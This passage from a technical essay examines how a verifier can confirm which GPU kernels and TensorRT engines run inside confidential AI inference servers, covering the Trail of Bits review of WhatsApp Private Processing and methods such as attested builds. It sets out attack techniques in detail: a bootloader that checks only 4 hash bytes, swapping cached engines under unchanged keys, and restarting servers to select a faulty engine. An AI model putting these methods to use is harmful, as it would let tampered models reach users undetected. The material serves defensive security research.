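Meta releases auditable artifacts, including binaries, to eligible researchers and withholds private ones, including models and system prompts. Meta does not say in its white paper which group the kernel cache belongs to, but it does say that private artifacts include no code, binaries or executables, and that the system never loads code privately. A cache of GPU machine code should therefore be auditable, unless Meta's definition of "code" excludes it.

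Researchers may also receive artifacts late. Meta may hold back an artifact, typically for up to 90 days, if it includes a security fix that another company has not yet announced. In 2025, VM images expired after three weeks, so an embargoed image could run on a server and expire weeks before any researcher received it. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta commit to a maximum delay and that, whenever an embargo made this impossible, an outside reviewer examine the changes and report publicly.

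### What a log entry proves

A valid proof for a kernel cache in a Predictor's attestation shows that Cloudflare signed the cache's digest for that namespace at the stated time. Meta can't later substitute a harmless cache and claim it was there all along, because the digests would differ.

The log also makes it harder for Meta to target one person. To spy on a particular user with a special cache, Meta would have to log that cache's digest, and researchers might notice it. Private Processing also hides the user's identity and IP address while Meta's systems choose a server, so Meta would have trouble directing that user's request to the special cache.

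The proof does not show how Meta produced the cache. If an engineer added a few instructions to the attention kernel before the release, the altered cache would pass every check from the log to the phone. Without a reproducible build, a researcher could find the added instructions only by obtaining the cache and analysing its machine code.

None of the twelve namespaces is for build instructions or saved tuning choices. Without these, a researcher who tried to rebuild the cache could find a mismatch but, like the clinic's auditor, be unable to conclude anything from it.

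The log requires some trust in Cloudflare. Meta's log is a simple list of signed entries. It lacks the Merkle tree that many transparency logs use, a structure of linked hashes that lets anyone check that old entries are unchanged. Hess and colleagues pointed out that Cloudflare could give one researcher a digest for an entry and later give another researcher a different one, and the two would have to compare every entry to discover this. If each entry included a hash of the log's previous state, they would only need to compare the latest hash.

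The reviewers rated this issue as informational, because an attack would require Meta and Cloudflare to work together. Meta gave the same reason for leaving it open, but said future versions would not depend on trusting one outside company. The October 2026 white paper still describes a simple log.

### What Trail of Bits found

The review took place in February 2025. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, of which 8 were high severity, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, Meta resolved 16 of them before launch and partly resolved 4. It left 8 open, all of low or informational severity.

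One of the high-severity issues was that nobody outside Meta could reproduce the VM images. Private Processing's design assumes that someone will probably find any malicious code in an image eventually, not that every image is free of it. Hess and colleagues concluded that one Meta engineer could add malicious code that nobody, including Meta's own security staff, would be likely to find. At the time, the bootloader was a hand-compiled binary stored in an internal folder.

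In their example, an engineer changes the bootloader so that it compares only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. The bootloader behaves normally in tests, and Meta logs the new image during a routine update. The engineer then makes a malicious initrd and varies some unused bytes until the first 4 bytes of its hash match. Four bytes have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so the search could take only minutes on an ordinary computer. The malicious initrd gives the engineer full control of the VM, but the launch digest still matches the log.

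In response, Meta set up automatic builds that record which source code each binary came from. Every binary in the image is now either built from source code under version control or matched to a list of approved checksums. Meta also moved the Predictor to vLLM, which is open source. The reviewers marked the issue as partly resolved because these records help Meta check its own builds but do not let outsiders reproduce them.

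Meta told the reviewers that it was working towards greater reproducibility. It wrote in its 2026 white paper that researchers can inspect artifacts and "reproduce their role in close-to-production environments". This seems to mean researchers can run the files, which helps find bugs but does not show which source code the files were built from.

The reviewers also found that a failed verification check did not stop the VM's main program from starting. One service verified model weights and prompts against the log, and another ran the main program. The configuration specified their order, but the line that should have made the second service depend on the first succeeding had no effect, because Meta's image-building tool ignored that part of the file. When the reviewers altered an artifact, the verification service reported an error, but the main program started anyway, and users would not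 have been able to tell.

They rated this issue as low severity, and Meta fixed it. In a later test, the main program did not start after a failed check. But a similar mistake could be more serious for a kernel cache, because the altered file would contain code. The launch measurement would not reveal the mistake, since the faulty configuration was part of the approved image. An auditor should therefore deliberately corrupt a cache and confirm that the server does not start.

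Another high-severity issue was that phones and VMs did not check which namespace a proof came from, so an engineer could have logged a malicious image in a test namespace that nobody monitored. By the second review, phones and VMs accepted proofs only from a set of trusted namespaces. The 2026 white paper describes stricter rules, under which each service has its own list of required artifacts and namespaces.

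### Apple's Private Cloud Compute on NVIDIA GPUs

Apple has run some of its AI features on servers with its own chips since 2024, in a system called Private Cloud Compute. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the system would also run in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. According to NVIDIA, these are Blackwell GPUs, a newer generation than the H100s that Gu and colleagues studied.

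Apple promised to publish all binaries for the new servers, as it does for its servers with Apple chips. It also promised public research tools and access to live servers in a research mode through its bug bounty programme. Apple's offer is broader than Meta's because anyone could download the binaries. Apple's devices will trust only software that Apple has approved.

The promise should cover any kernels that Apple compiles in advance and ships with its software. It probably would not cover kernels compiled on the server, and Apple has not said whether its servers compile any. Apple has a practical reason to ship kernels precompiled, because it frequently restarts its shared inference software for security and recompiling them each time would be wasteful.

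Apple said it would publish an updated security guide later in 2026. The guide does not seem to have come out by early December, so there is no public description of how the new servers handle GPU code.

Public binaries would let researchers look for flaws, but not confirm which source code the binaries came from. Outside researchers have found flaws in Private Cloud Compute. In Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), a researcher describes a $150,000 award from Apple for a path traversal bug, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. An accidental flaw like this can be easier to find than a deliberately hidden backdoor.

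### OpenPcc's claim of reproducible builds

*OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source system that offers similar privacy on hardware anyone can buy. The paper rates OpenPcc and six earlier designs on seven properties, including reproducible builds, and gives OpenPcc full marks on all seven. Apple's system gets half marks for reproducible builds because outsiders can inspect its binaries but can't rebuild them.

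The full mark for reproducible builds describes what the researchers intend to build, and it contradicts the paper's own section on future work. The prototype starts from a Debian image, which the researchers say "stops short" of what they require. They list a reproducible VM image and a transparency log as work still to do, and say that nobody has yet solved matching VM measurements across independent rebuilds at production scale.

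The paper's intended standard calls for public source code and build settings for every binary inside the trusted part of the system, which should include GPU kernels. But the paper does not discuss kernels compiled at run time. Its prototype serves an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with vLLM 0.8.5, which probably compiles some of its kernels at start-up. Identical server images would therefore not prove that two servers run identical kernels. The kernels may often match, since vLLM leaves timing-based tuning off by default, but the paper reports no test of this.

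The prototype's client would not detect a difference in any case. Its attestation covers both the Intel processor and the NVIDIA GPU. The client checks that the GPU is an H100 with secure boot on and debugging off, and that the GPU's measurements match the reference values. For the VM's software, the only digest among the listed checks is MRTD, which in this system identifies the firmware. Intel processors record later stages of start-up in separate registers. If the client checks only MRTD for the VM's software, and the firmware does not verify what it loads, an operator could replace vLLM and still pass the checks.

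## Whether measuring the compiler's inputs is enough

A client can check the whole VM image, including vLLM, its compilers and the kernel source, and still have no reference digest for the kernels that the server compiles at start-up. But it has checked the compilers and source that produce those kernels, and that might be enough to trust them without a digest.

### The set of possible outputs

A formula makes the argument easier to examine:

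A = C(S, F, H, N)

Here A is the compiled artifact, C the compiler, S the model and source code, F the flags and libraries, H the GPU, and N the timing noise during the build. N can also stand for other chance effects, such as the random symbol names that nvcc inserts.

A verifier can get reference values for C, S and F, because they consist of files that someone can publish. The GPU's attestation report identifies the GPU and its firmware. Nobody can publish N in advance or repeat it exactly, so the known inputs do not determine A. They determine only a set R of artifacts that the compiler could produce from them:

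R = { C(S, F, H, n) : n is any noise that could occur }

In the earlier example with two layers and two data layouts, R has two likely members: the engine with tactics A and C, and the one with tactics B and D. If a build is reproducible, R has only one member. Replaying saved tuning choices makes those choices part of F, which can also reduce R to one member.

The argument for measuring inputs is that if a measured compiler ran untampered on measured inputs, and the server loaded its output unchanged, then A lies in R. The verifier doesn't need to know which member of R the server has, so the clinic would no longer reject an honest server because TensorRT picked a different tactic.

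Measuring the compiler's inputs gives weaker evidence than a matching rebuild. When an auditor compares the company's artifact with a rebuilt one, interference with the company's build usually shows up as a difference, whatever its cause. Without a rebuild, the verifier has nothing to compare the artifact with and can't tell from its digest whether it belongs to R. The evidence covers only the build process, so a gap in that process can go unnoticed.

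The clinic therefore has to be confident that the measurements cover every input, that the compiler is trustworthy, that nothing replaces the output before the server loads it, and that every member of R is acceptable.

### Inputs outside the measurement

A compiler reads more than source code and flags. Arko and Asad say that build scripts, environment variables, Linux kernel parameters, file systems and devices also matter in a build.

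A verifier who measured only the model, TensorRT and the flags would miss writable caches, which may hold timings or compiled code from an earlier build. For example, PyTorch's integration with TensorRT always uses a timing cache, which it keeps by default in `/tmp/torch_tensorrt_engine_cache/timing_cache.bin`.

A plugin is an input that also runs code during the build. TensorRT's builder loads the plugin library into its own process, so a malicious plugin could alter the builder's memory without changing the digest of the builder's file.

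Environment settings can redirect a compiler to other files. For example, Triton can load hand-edited kernels in place of its own output. Trail of Bits found that environment variables loaded after the measurement could make a VM in WhatsApp's Private Processing run unmeasured code. Meta has since fixed this flaw.

Listing every input is difficult even for a tool designed to do it. The package manager Nix builds each program from a recipe, called a derivation, in a sandbox meant to hide everything the recipe does not mention. *The Nix sandbox is a hidden input* (Zakaria, 2026) tests this with a recipe that writes "2 + 2 = 4" if a file called `/truth` is missing. The default sandbox has no such file. When Zakaria used a Nix option to add one containing the number 5, the same recipe wrote "2 + 2 = 5". The option belongs to the Nix installation, so the recipe was byte-for-byte identical in both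 builds.

Zakaria had run into the problem while building OpenJDK, an open-source version of Java, from recipes written for a related system called Guix. Guix's sandbox does not contain `/bin/sh`, the standard command interpreter, so one build script fails there and Guix ignores the failure. Nix normally provides `/bin/sh`, so the script ran and the build produced a broken program without reporting an error. Two copies of Nix with the same version number can differ in whether they provide `/bin/sh` by default, because that depends on how Nix was compiled.

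A GPU compiler's behavior can also depend on whether a file exists. For example, Triton looks for a cached kernel before it compiles one. A list of the files that a compiler read would omit any it looked for but did not find.

Repeating a build can reveal missing inputs. Wheeler's dissertation on detecting tampered compilers, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), recommends first regenerating a program from its recorded inputs. Wheeler found that this often fails because organizations have not recorded everything they need. In an experiment with the GCC compiler, the output depended on the full path of the working directory because the build wrote that path into the program.

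Autotuning makes this test ambiguous. If two builds differ, the cause may be timing noise or an input that nobody recorded. A company that plans to rely on measured inputs therefore still has reason to try a build that replays the autotuner's choices. If a second machine then produces the same file, the list of inputs is probably close to complete.

Restricting what the compiler can reach may be easier than listing everything it reads. A server can start from a fully measured image, with empty caches in protected memory and no files from the host. Every file available to the compiler is then in the image or comes from measured software. The host can still influence the build through virtual devices, the clock and the amount of memory it provides. The fake ACPI device in Meta's review shows that data from the host can be dangerous unless the VM checks it.

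### Ken Thompson's compiler attack

A compiler's digest identifies the file that ran. If it matches the TensorRT release that NVIDIA distributes to everyone, the company cannot have used a special version on the clinic's server. But the match does not show that NVIDIA's release does what NVIDIA says it does.

Publishing the compiler's source code would not settle the matter either. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explained why in a lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. The attack has three steps:

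1. The attacker changes a C compiler's source so that it recognizes Unix's login program and adds a back door. The compiled login program then accepts a password known to the attacker as well as the correct one.
2. The attacker adds code that recognizes the compiler's own source and inserts both changes into the result.
3. The attacker compiles this source, installs the result as the official compiler and restores the original source.

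The compiler source and the login program source are now both clean. But anyone who compiles the clean compiler source with the installed compiler gets another altered compiler, which adds the back door to the login program again.

An ordinary rebuild would not reveal the alteration. The altered compiler can reproduce itself exactly, so auditors who start with it will all get the same digest.

### Diverse double-compiling

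Wheeler developed a way to detect the attack with a second compiler from an independent source. The idea came from a short post by Henry Spencer in 1998. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler was built by compiling its own source with itself, and the auditor does the following:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. Call the result stage 1.
2. Compile the same source again, this time with stage 1. Call the result stage 2.
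3. Compare stage 2 with the suspect compiler, byte for byte.

Stage 1 will not match the suspect compiler, because the second compiler translates the source into different machine instructions. But stage 1 should behave as the source specifies, as an honest copy of the suspect compiler would, so both should write the same file when given the same source. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's alteration, stage 2 will lack it and the files will differ.

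The second compiler may be slow or have unrelated bugs. It may even be malicious, as long as nothing in it affects this test. An attacker would have to compromise both compilers in compatible ways to evade the test.

Wheeler gave a formal proof of the method and tried it on four compilers, including GCC 3.0.4, for which he used Intel's compiler as the second compiler. The GCC files did not match at first. After a long search, Wheeler found that GCC's build process copied one library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it. Once that was corrected, the files were identical.

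*Verifying go reproducible builds* applies the same principle to the tools a build starts from. It describes building an early version of the Go language's tools with both GCC and Clang, on two Linux distributions, and then using each result to build later versions. The resulting bytes were the same every time.

Helsing's *Trusting trust* describes a different approach, which starts from a 256-byte program that a person can read in full. That program builds slightly larger tools, which eventually build GCC. Helsing acknowledges that its audit still relies on an operating system it has not checked and on a copy of Nix built by an unaudited compiler.

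### Why closed GPU compilers limit the check

Wheeler's diverse double-compiling requires the suspect compiler's source, a second compiler that can process it, and a deterministic compilation. TensorRT and Triton are ordinary programs that run on the CPU, and the tools that compile them do not time GPU kernels, so timing noise is not an obstacle even though both autotune GPU code. An auditor could check a C++ compiler with this method, then use that compiler to build the open-source parts of Triton or XLA.

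The difficulty comes at the last stage of compilation, where Triton relies on ptxas, NVIDIA's assembler. *PTXAS v13.0*, which is based on reverse engineering, describes ptxas as a fully proprietary 37.7-megabyte program with no LLVM code. Because NVIDIA does not publish the source, an outside auditor has nothing to compile in the first step. Other programs can generate SASS for some GPUs, but the auditor would still need the source of ptxas.

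Thompson noted that an attacker could just as well alter an assembler as a compiler, and that alterations become harder to detect at lower levels. Someone who altered a ptxas release could affect any kernel assembled with it, and the PTX would look normal. The attack would not need ptxas to compile itself, which it can't do because it produces only GPU code. The driver's PTX translator presents the same problem.

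A verifier that accepts these tools has to trust NVIDIA, but it already trusts NVIDIA to make the GPU and sign its attestation key. The closed compiler therefore doesn't add another company to trust, though it adds a large body of code in which a mistake or a rogue engineer's change could go unnoticed. Pinning a widely distributed release reduces the risk somewhat, because an attacker would have to hide the change from every customer who uses it.

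### Cache keys and content digests

A trustworthy compiler does not help if the server loads something other than the compiler's output. Caches create this risk because a server usually looks up an artifact by a key computed from the build's inputs, then loads whatever file it finds there.

PyTorch's optional cache for TensorRT engines is an example. As described earlier, PyTorch makes the cache key by setting the weights to zero and hashing the rest of the graph. According to the user guide, the key is a SHA-256 hash of the graph's structure, the input shapes and number formats, and the settings that affect the engine. In both descriptions, the key leaves out the weights and the bytes of the stored engine.

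If someone with write access to the cache replaces a stored engine with one that gives different answers, the server computes the same key as before and loads the altered engine. PyTorch saves the original input specifications to check them on reload, but the altered engine can accept the same inputs. The documentation doesn't describe checking the engine itself against a digest. An engine's name in the cache can therefore look like its SHA-256 fingerprint without matching it.

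| | Lookup key | Content digest |
|---|---|---|
| Computed from | Graph, input specifications and settings | The engine's bytes |
| Known before the build | Yes | Only if the build is reproducible |
| Changes if someone replaces the engine | No | Yes |
| Suitable use | Finding a stored engine | Checking that it is the expected one |

A server can use both. Measured software can record the engine's digest immediately after the build, keep it in protected memory, and check it each time it loads the file. Alternatively, the server can start with an empty cache that nobody else can write to, but then it has to compile again after every restart.

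Similarly, the hash in a Nix output's path depends by default on how Nix made the output, not on what it contains, as Nix's *Input-addressing derivation outputs* explains. In the experiment with `/truth`, the correct and incorrect sums therefore had the same path. The broken copy of OpenJDK caused more trouble because Zakaria had already uploaded it to a shared cache. Even after Zakaria found the cause, Nix kept downloading the broken copy, since a correct build had the same path.

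Arko and Asad conclude that a derivation's hash does not prove that the builder or the local tools ran honestly. Nix caches can sign a statement that a particular recipe produced a particular output. But a contributor to the forum thread *What guarantees do signatures by binary caches give?* points out that anyone who accepts the signature has to trust whoever ran the build.

Even if outputs were named by their contents, users would still need someone to confirm that a file came from the intended recipe. Nix offers this naming as an experimental feature, which lets users check that a downloaded file's bytes match its name. *Demystifying Nix's Intensional Model* (2025) notes that one recipe can have several content-based paths if its build is not reproducible. These paths correspond to different members of R. A trusted execution environment can provide a signed link between inputs and output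 that identifies which member a build produced.

### Weights supplied after the build

PyTorch refits a cached engine by loading the current model's weights into it. According to PyTorch's *Weight Refit*, PyTorch first creates a new TensorRT network description from the current model, then uses a map of parameter names to find the corresponding layers and copies the new weights into the existing engine. This is typically 80–95% faster than a full rebuild.

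A verifier may need more than digests of the engine and the current weights if the engine retains values from the model it was built for. In PyTorch's example, TensorRT stores the results of some operations as constants. Refitting can't update these constants, so developers either run those operations in PyTorch or rebuild the engine when the weights change.

TensorRT's weight-stripping option can leave some old values in the engine. According to NVIDIA's *Refitting an Engine*, the builder removes only weights whose absence doesn't interfere with its optimizations. By default, it also assumes that the developer will later supply exactly the same weights.

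NVIDIA tells developers to refit a stripped engine from the original ONNX model, but the refit function succeeds if it finds all the missing weights in the file, presumably without checking that their values are the original ones. Suppose a company builds a stripped engine from an altered model, then refits it with the genuine weights. The weights file would have the expected digest, but the engine could still contain some of the altered values. To rule this out, the verifier needs evidence that the company built the engine from the genuine model.

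PyTorch can compare a refitted engine's output with the original model's on sample inputs. According to PyTorch's *Refitting TensorRT Engines with Updated Weights*, this check is off by default and intended for development. If the outputs differ by more than normal rounding error, PyTorch only logs a warning.

Refitting can also make an attestation out of date. PyTorch recommends it as a way to swap adapters (small changes to a model's weights) in a few seconds. If a server swaps an adapter after sending its report, the report describes the old weights, and the server would have to measure the new ones and issue another report.

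### Whether every member of R is acceptable

A build can produce a bad engine even when nobody has tampered with it. In the forum thread *TensorRT 10.14 silently produces wrong detection scores for D-FINE (DETR-style) models*, a user reported that an object-detection network compiled with TensorRT 10.14 at default settings found no objects in a test image. The original network and an engine from TensorRT 10.8 each found 12. The 10.14 build printed "PASSED", and neither the build nor the inference run gave a relevant warning.

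The user also tested a larger version of the network and found that its accuracy depended on two settings that should not change what the network computes. Raising the limit on the builder's scratch memory reduced the number of detections in a video from 23 to 0. Fixing the batch size at 16, instead of allowing any size from 1 to 16, increased the number from 1 to 19. The user therefore suspected the choice of tactics.

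NVIDIA had not confirmed this explanation, and the user had changed the versions of CUDA and another NVIDIA library along with TensorRT. A newer version of TensorRT worked correctly. The different settings also change F, so these engines belong to different sets. But if the explanation is right, the candidates in a single build can include a faulty tactic as well as correct ones, and timing noise can determine which one ends up in the engine. Every measured input would have its expected digest whichever tactic was chosen.

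*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) shows that even an official, unmodified compiler can change a model's behaviour.

Strong typing in TensorRT 11 makes R less varied than in version 10, but it cannot rule out a faulty kernel. Nobody can test all of the roughly one million engines in the earlier 20-layer example, but a verifier may be able to test the one the server is using.

### Can an operator steer the choice?

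The machine's operator can't read a confidential VM's memory, but can still affect the GPU's speed. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists power capping among the functions of a server's management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to control the server. Some of these controls may be unavailable when a GPU is in confidential mode. The operator could also slow the GPU by reducing its cooling.

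A lower clock speed can change which of two tactics is faster. Suppose one tactic takes 40 microseconds and is limited by arithmetic, while another takes 44 and is limited by memory. If a power cap reduces the processor's clock by 20% but leaves the memory speed unchanged, the first tactic takes 50 microseconds and the second still takes about 44. The builder will then choose the second tactic in almost every build, whereas random timing noise of 1% would rarely lead it to do so. The operator who sets the cap has only crude control over these choices, because the cap slows arithmetic-limited tactics in every layer.

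Restarting the server gives the operator more precise control over which engine runs. The operator can build many engines from the same inputs on another machine, test them and select one. If the server builds its engine at start-up, the operator can restart the server until the attestation contains the selected engine's digest. A new VM has no record of earlier attempts, so the final attestation looks the same as one from a first build.

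The number of builds needed depends on how many choices the operator wants to control. If each choice has an even chance of going the operator's way, controlling 10 takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, builds on average. At ten minutes per build, that is about a week on one GPU. Controlling 20 takes about a million builds, which is about 20 years on one GPU or a week on 1,000 GPUs.

Neither method lets the operator add code, because the engine still belongs to R. Slow kernels and favourable rounding remain possible, as they do with a company's tuning file, but a faulty engine could do more harm. If one build in 1,000 produced an engine that missed most objects in an image, clients of honest servers would rarely encounter it, but an operator who wanted it could expect to get it after about a week of restarts. A verifier should therefore judge R by its worst member when the operator might be hostile.

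Replaying a published set of tuning choices prevents this kind of steering at start-up, because the builder ignores new timings, so a restart selects the same tactics. The company could still search for a favourable combination before publishing its choices, but it would have to use that combination for every client, and auditors could examine the resulting engine.

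## Building inside a trusted execution environment

If replay doesn't produce identical files, nobody can regenerate the company's engine, but the company can still provide evidence of how it made the engine by running the build inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). In this attested build, measured software hashes the inputs, compiles them and hashes the result, and the processor signs a report that links these digests. The clinic can then use the engine's digest from the report as the reference value for every server that loads the engine.

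Timing noise does not affect this check, because the report contains the digest of the engine produced by that particular build, whichever tactics TensorRT chose. However, the clinic has to trust the TEE and the software that ran the build.

### Separating the build from the record

A build often runs code that comes with the project, such as scripts that generate files. A TEE keeps out the machine's operator but does not isolate programs in the same VM from each other. A malicious build script could therefore compile altered source and then replace the recorded source digest with the digest of a clean copy.

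Hugenroth and colleagues prevent this with a sandbox inside the TEE. A small program called the Enclave Client stays outside the sandbox and keeps the record:

1. The host starts a new VM from a public image. The launch measurement covers the Enclave Client, the sandbox software and, in the prototype, the compilers.
2. The sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions and reports their hash to the Enclave Client. No project code has run yet.
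3. The Enclave Client stores the hash and refuses any later replacement. The build then starts, and from this point the Enclave Client treats everything in the sandbox as untrusted.
4. When the build finishes, the sandbox reports the hash of the output file.
5. The Enclave Client requests a signed report containing the launch measurement, the source hash and the output hash. The company publishes this report with the file and in a transparency log, and the host destroys the VM.

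The output hash comes from untrusted code, so a malicious script could report the hash of a file it did not compile from the visible source. But the source hash also covers the script, so an auditor who reads the source can find the malicious code.

The researchers modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols. Tamarin found attacks when the verifier skipped the checks and none when it performed them. The model assumes that the TEE itself is secure.

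### What an attested build costs

The prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE, and works with GitHub Actions, a popular build service. A project typically has to change fewer than ten lines of its build configuration. The test projects included the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler, and five packages that Debian still could not reproduce.

| Build | Ordinary server | TEE, standard sandbox | TEE, hardened sandbox |
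|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven targets in sequence | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min (+14%) | 2 h 14 min (+62%) |
| Clang, compilation only | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
| Neovim, compilation only | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |

Neovim, a text editor, compiled faster in the TEE, probably because the enclave keeps all its files in memory. The hardened sandbox is slower because it intercepts every system call. The build times exclude VM startup, which takes 42 seconds on average. A build service could avoid this wait by starting some VMs in advance.

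At the same rates, a ten-minute engine build with the standard sandbox would take about two minutes longer. Nobody has measured this. The prototype could not build a TensorRT engine because Nitro Enclaves have no direct access to other hardware and TensorRT needs a GPU.

### Kettle and the reproducible builder

Kettle, an open-source system by Arko and Asad, runs builds in confidential VMs on AMD and Intel processors. It describes each build in a provenance document that uses SLSA, an industry format other security tools can already read. The document lists the source commit, the digests of the dependencies, compilers and output files, and a random number from whoever requested the build.

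This document is too long for the hardware report, which has only 64 bytes for data from the VM. Kettle therefore puts the document's 32-byte SHA-256 digest in the first half of that space and the random number in the second. Any change to the document would change its digest, so the processor's signature on the report also protects the document.

A verifier makes three checks:

1. The signature on the report traces back to the processor's manufacturer, and the launch measurement is on a list of accepted Kettle releases.
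2. The document's hash matches the digest in the report.
3. The downloaded file's hash matches the output digest in the document.

Kettle also arranges the input digests in a Merkle tree, so a company can prove that a particular library was among the inputs without revealing the others.

The first check is reliable only if the list of accepted releases is. Suppose the company modified Kettle to always record the digest of the public model, whatever model it had compiled. The processor would still sign the report, and only the launch measurement would differ from the genuine release's. If the clinic got its list from the company, the company could have put the modified version on it.

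The builder image must therefore be reproducible, so that anyone can rebuild it from public source and compute the genuine measurement. Hugenroth and colleagues recommended this for the first image but left it to future work. Arko and Asad did this for Kettle, using a toolchain designed for deterministic builds.

With a trusted execution environment, the builder has to be reproducible rather than the engine. The builder is ordinary software, and building its image does not depend on GPU timings. An auditor needs to rebuild the image only once per release, however many engines that release produces. An image for TensorRT would include NVIDIA's closed-source libraries, but the auditor could copy in NVIDIA's published files instead of compiling them.

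Kettle does not yet have an inner sandbox like the one Hugenroth and colleagues use, though its developers plan to add one. They write that a user's build cannot interfere with the provenance document because Kettle's orchestrator runs in a separate VM, but they also describe Kettle assembling the document inside the build VM, where a malicious script might reach it. For TensorRT, the main risk would come from plugins.

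### A statement for a TensorRT engine

Nobody seems to have published an attested TensorRT build, so the following statement is a hypothetical one that combines the two designs with the inputs described in earlier sections.

| Field | What it identifies |
|---|---|
| Model digest | The network and its weights |
| Launch measurement of the builder image | The recording software, TensorRT and the CUDA libraries |
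| Digest of the flags and other settings | The memory limit, optimization level, input sizes and so on |
| Digests of any plugin libraries | Extra code that the builder loads |
| Digest of the timing cache before the build | The saved choices, or an empty cache |
| Digest of the timing cache after the build | The choices that an auditor would need for a replay |
| GPU type, firmware and driver versions | The hardware and software that ran the timings |
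| Digest of the GPU's attestation report | Evidence for the previous field |
| Engine digest | The reference value |

The builder would hash this statement and put the digest in the processor's report, as Kettle does. The clinic would check the statement once and confirm that the model digest belongs to the model the company advertises. After that, the clinic would only have to compare the engine digest with the one each server reports. An auditor would have to rebuild the builder image but not the engine.

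The statement would meet the previous section's conditions for complete inputs and an unchanged output, but not those for a trustworthy compiler and an acceptable result.

The closest published work is PAL\*M (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), a system that attests operations on language models, including quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits. It runs on an Intel confidential VM with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Software in the VM hashes the original model, the settings and the new model, and adds the GPU's attestation to the record. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, attested quantization took 813 seconds, versus 774 seconds without these measurements. Hashing accounted for 28 seconds of the difference and attestation for about one.

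Although quantization produces new weights rather than machine code, an engine build also takes a model and settings and outputs a file, so its overhead could be small too.

### Why the builder needs a confidential GPU

The builder needs the same type of GPU as the servers because TensorRT tunes and compiles the engine for the GPU it is using.

The GPU must also be in confidential mode. An ordinary GPU is outside the TEE, so the machine's operator could read the weights on it or interfere with its results. The operator could falsify timings to steer the choice of tactics much more precisely than a power cap would allow. If TensorRT uses the GPU to precompute constants, the operator could also change values that end up in the engine. The builder should check the GPU's attestation report before starting the build.

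Asad and Grunseid (2026) conclude in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that an autotuner's choice of tactics cannot be trusted in confidential mode, because CUDA's event timer can return negative durations. NVIDIA restricts precise timers in this mode so that attackers cannot use them to learn secrets.

The tests covered vLLM, SGLang and a training framework, not TensorRT. If TensorRT relies on the same timer, an attested build could produce a slow engine, although the statement about its origin would still be correct. Patches for SGLang include an autotuner that reads a different clock on the GPU, but users cannot patch TensorRT's closed builder in the same way.

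The company could avoid the problem by tuning on an ordinary GPU and replaying the timing cache in the attested build. The cache would then be an untrusted input, but a low-risk one if the builder used the same flags as the rebuild procedure.

An engine tuned on an ordinary GPU may not be the fastest one for a confidential server. Asad and Grunseid found that launching a kernel took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 otherwise. Tuning could therefore favour tactics that use many small kernels, which would add more launch time in confidential mode.

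### Compiling on the server and recording the result

A server that compiles its kernels at start-up can record them in a runtime register. Protected hardware or isolated software keeps this register separate from the operating system. Intel's confidential VMs have such registers. On AMD processors, a virtual security chip in a more privileged part of the VM can provide them.

Software cannot overwrite such a register, only extend it. To add an entry, it supplies a digest, and the register's new value becomes

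new value = hash(old value, digest)

If a server records engine E and then kernel K, the final register value depends on both digests and their order. Software that later takes over the VM can add entries but cannot remove E. The verifier recomputes the value from a log of entries sent by the server and compares it with the register value in the signed report.

*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes how the Linux kernel can keep such a log automatically. The kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture hashes files as programs access them, following a policy the operator sets. This could cover a Triton cache on disk, but it would miss code that exists only in memory, such as SASS the driver has just translated from PTX, unless the program that created the code recorded it separately.

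The log records exactly which files the server used, but the verifier still has no reference values for freshly tuned kernels. It has to check the build process instead, by confirming that a known image started with empty caches and compiled known inputs.

| | Separate attested build | Compilation in the serving VM |
|---|---|---|
| Engine digests | One for all servers with the same type of GPU | Possibly a new one for each server and each start |
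| Verifier's task | Check one build statement, then compare digests | Judge the build process on every server |
| Testing before use | An auditor can test the engine in advance | Nobody can test it until the server has built it |
| Compiler on the server | Not needed | Needed |
| Selecting an engine by repeated builds | Possible before publication, but every client gets the same engine | Possible for a single client |

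A separate build is usually better for a verifier. Recording the engine's digest still helps when a server must compile its own engine. If researchers later find that an engine is faulty, clients can search old logs for its digest and refuse any server that reports it.

### Private models and private source code

If the company keeps the model secret, the clinic learns little from a digest in a build statement. The clinic would know that the engine came from a file with that digest, but no outsider could examine the file.

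Imamura proposes running automated audits inside a TEE to address this. An audit could be a security scan, a formal proof or a benchmark. Two certificates link its results to the running program:

- The build certificate contains the digests of the source code and build settings, and the measurement of the finished program.
- The audit certificate contains the same two digests, the settings of the audit and its results.

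The verifier checks that the source and settings digests agree across the two certificates, and that the measurement matches the one from the server. It never receives the source code or the program. The builder and the auditing software must be open to inspection because the verifier relies on them instead of the company.

For the clinic, the auditing software could run a medical benchmark on the secret weights and sign their digest together with the score. The engine statement would then show that the same weights went into the engine. But compilation can change how a model behaves, so a benchmark of the finished engine would be better evidence. Imamura's design allows this, since the auditing software can also audit a compiled program directly.

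A company could run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, so Imamura recommends that the relying party decide in advance which audits it requires. Digests also pose a small risk to secrecy. A digest hides a file only if nobody can guess its contents, which is true of weights but perhaps not of a short list of common build flags.

The working prototype covers only a small part of the proposal. It checks the syntax of a Python script, scans it with a security tool called Bandit and produces an audit certificate. It runs on Intel SGX, an older kind of TEE that protects a single program instead of a whole VM. It does not include a GPU or an attested build.

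A company that rents its build machines may also want to hide the model from whoever operates them. In Kettle's confidential mode, the company first checks an attestation from the empty build VM. It then sends its files over an encrypted connection that ends inside the VM, so the host never has a readable copy.

### Proving a compilation with mathematics

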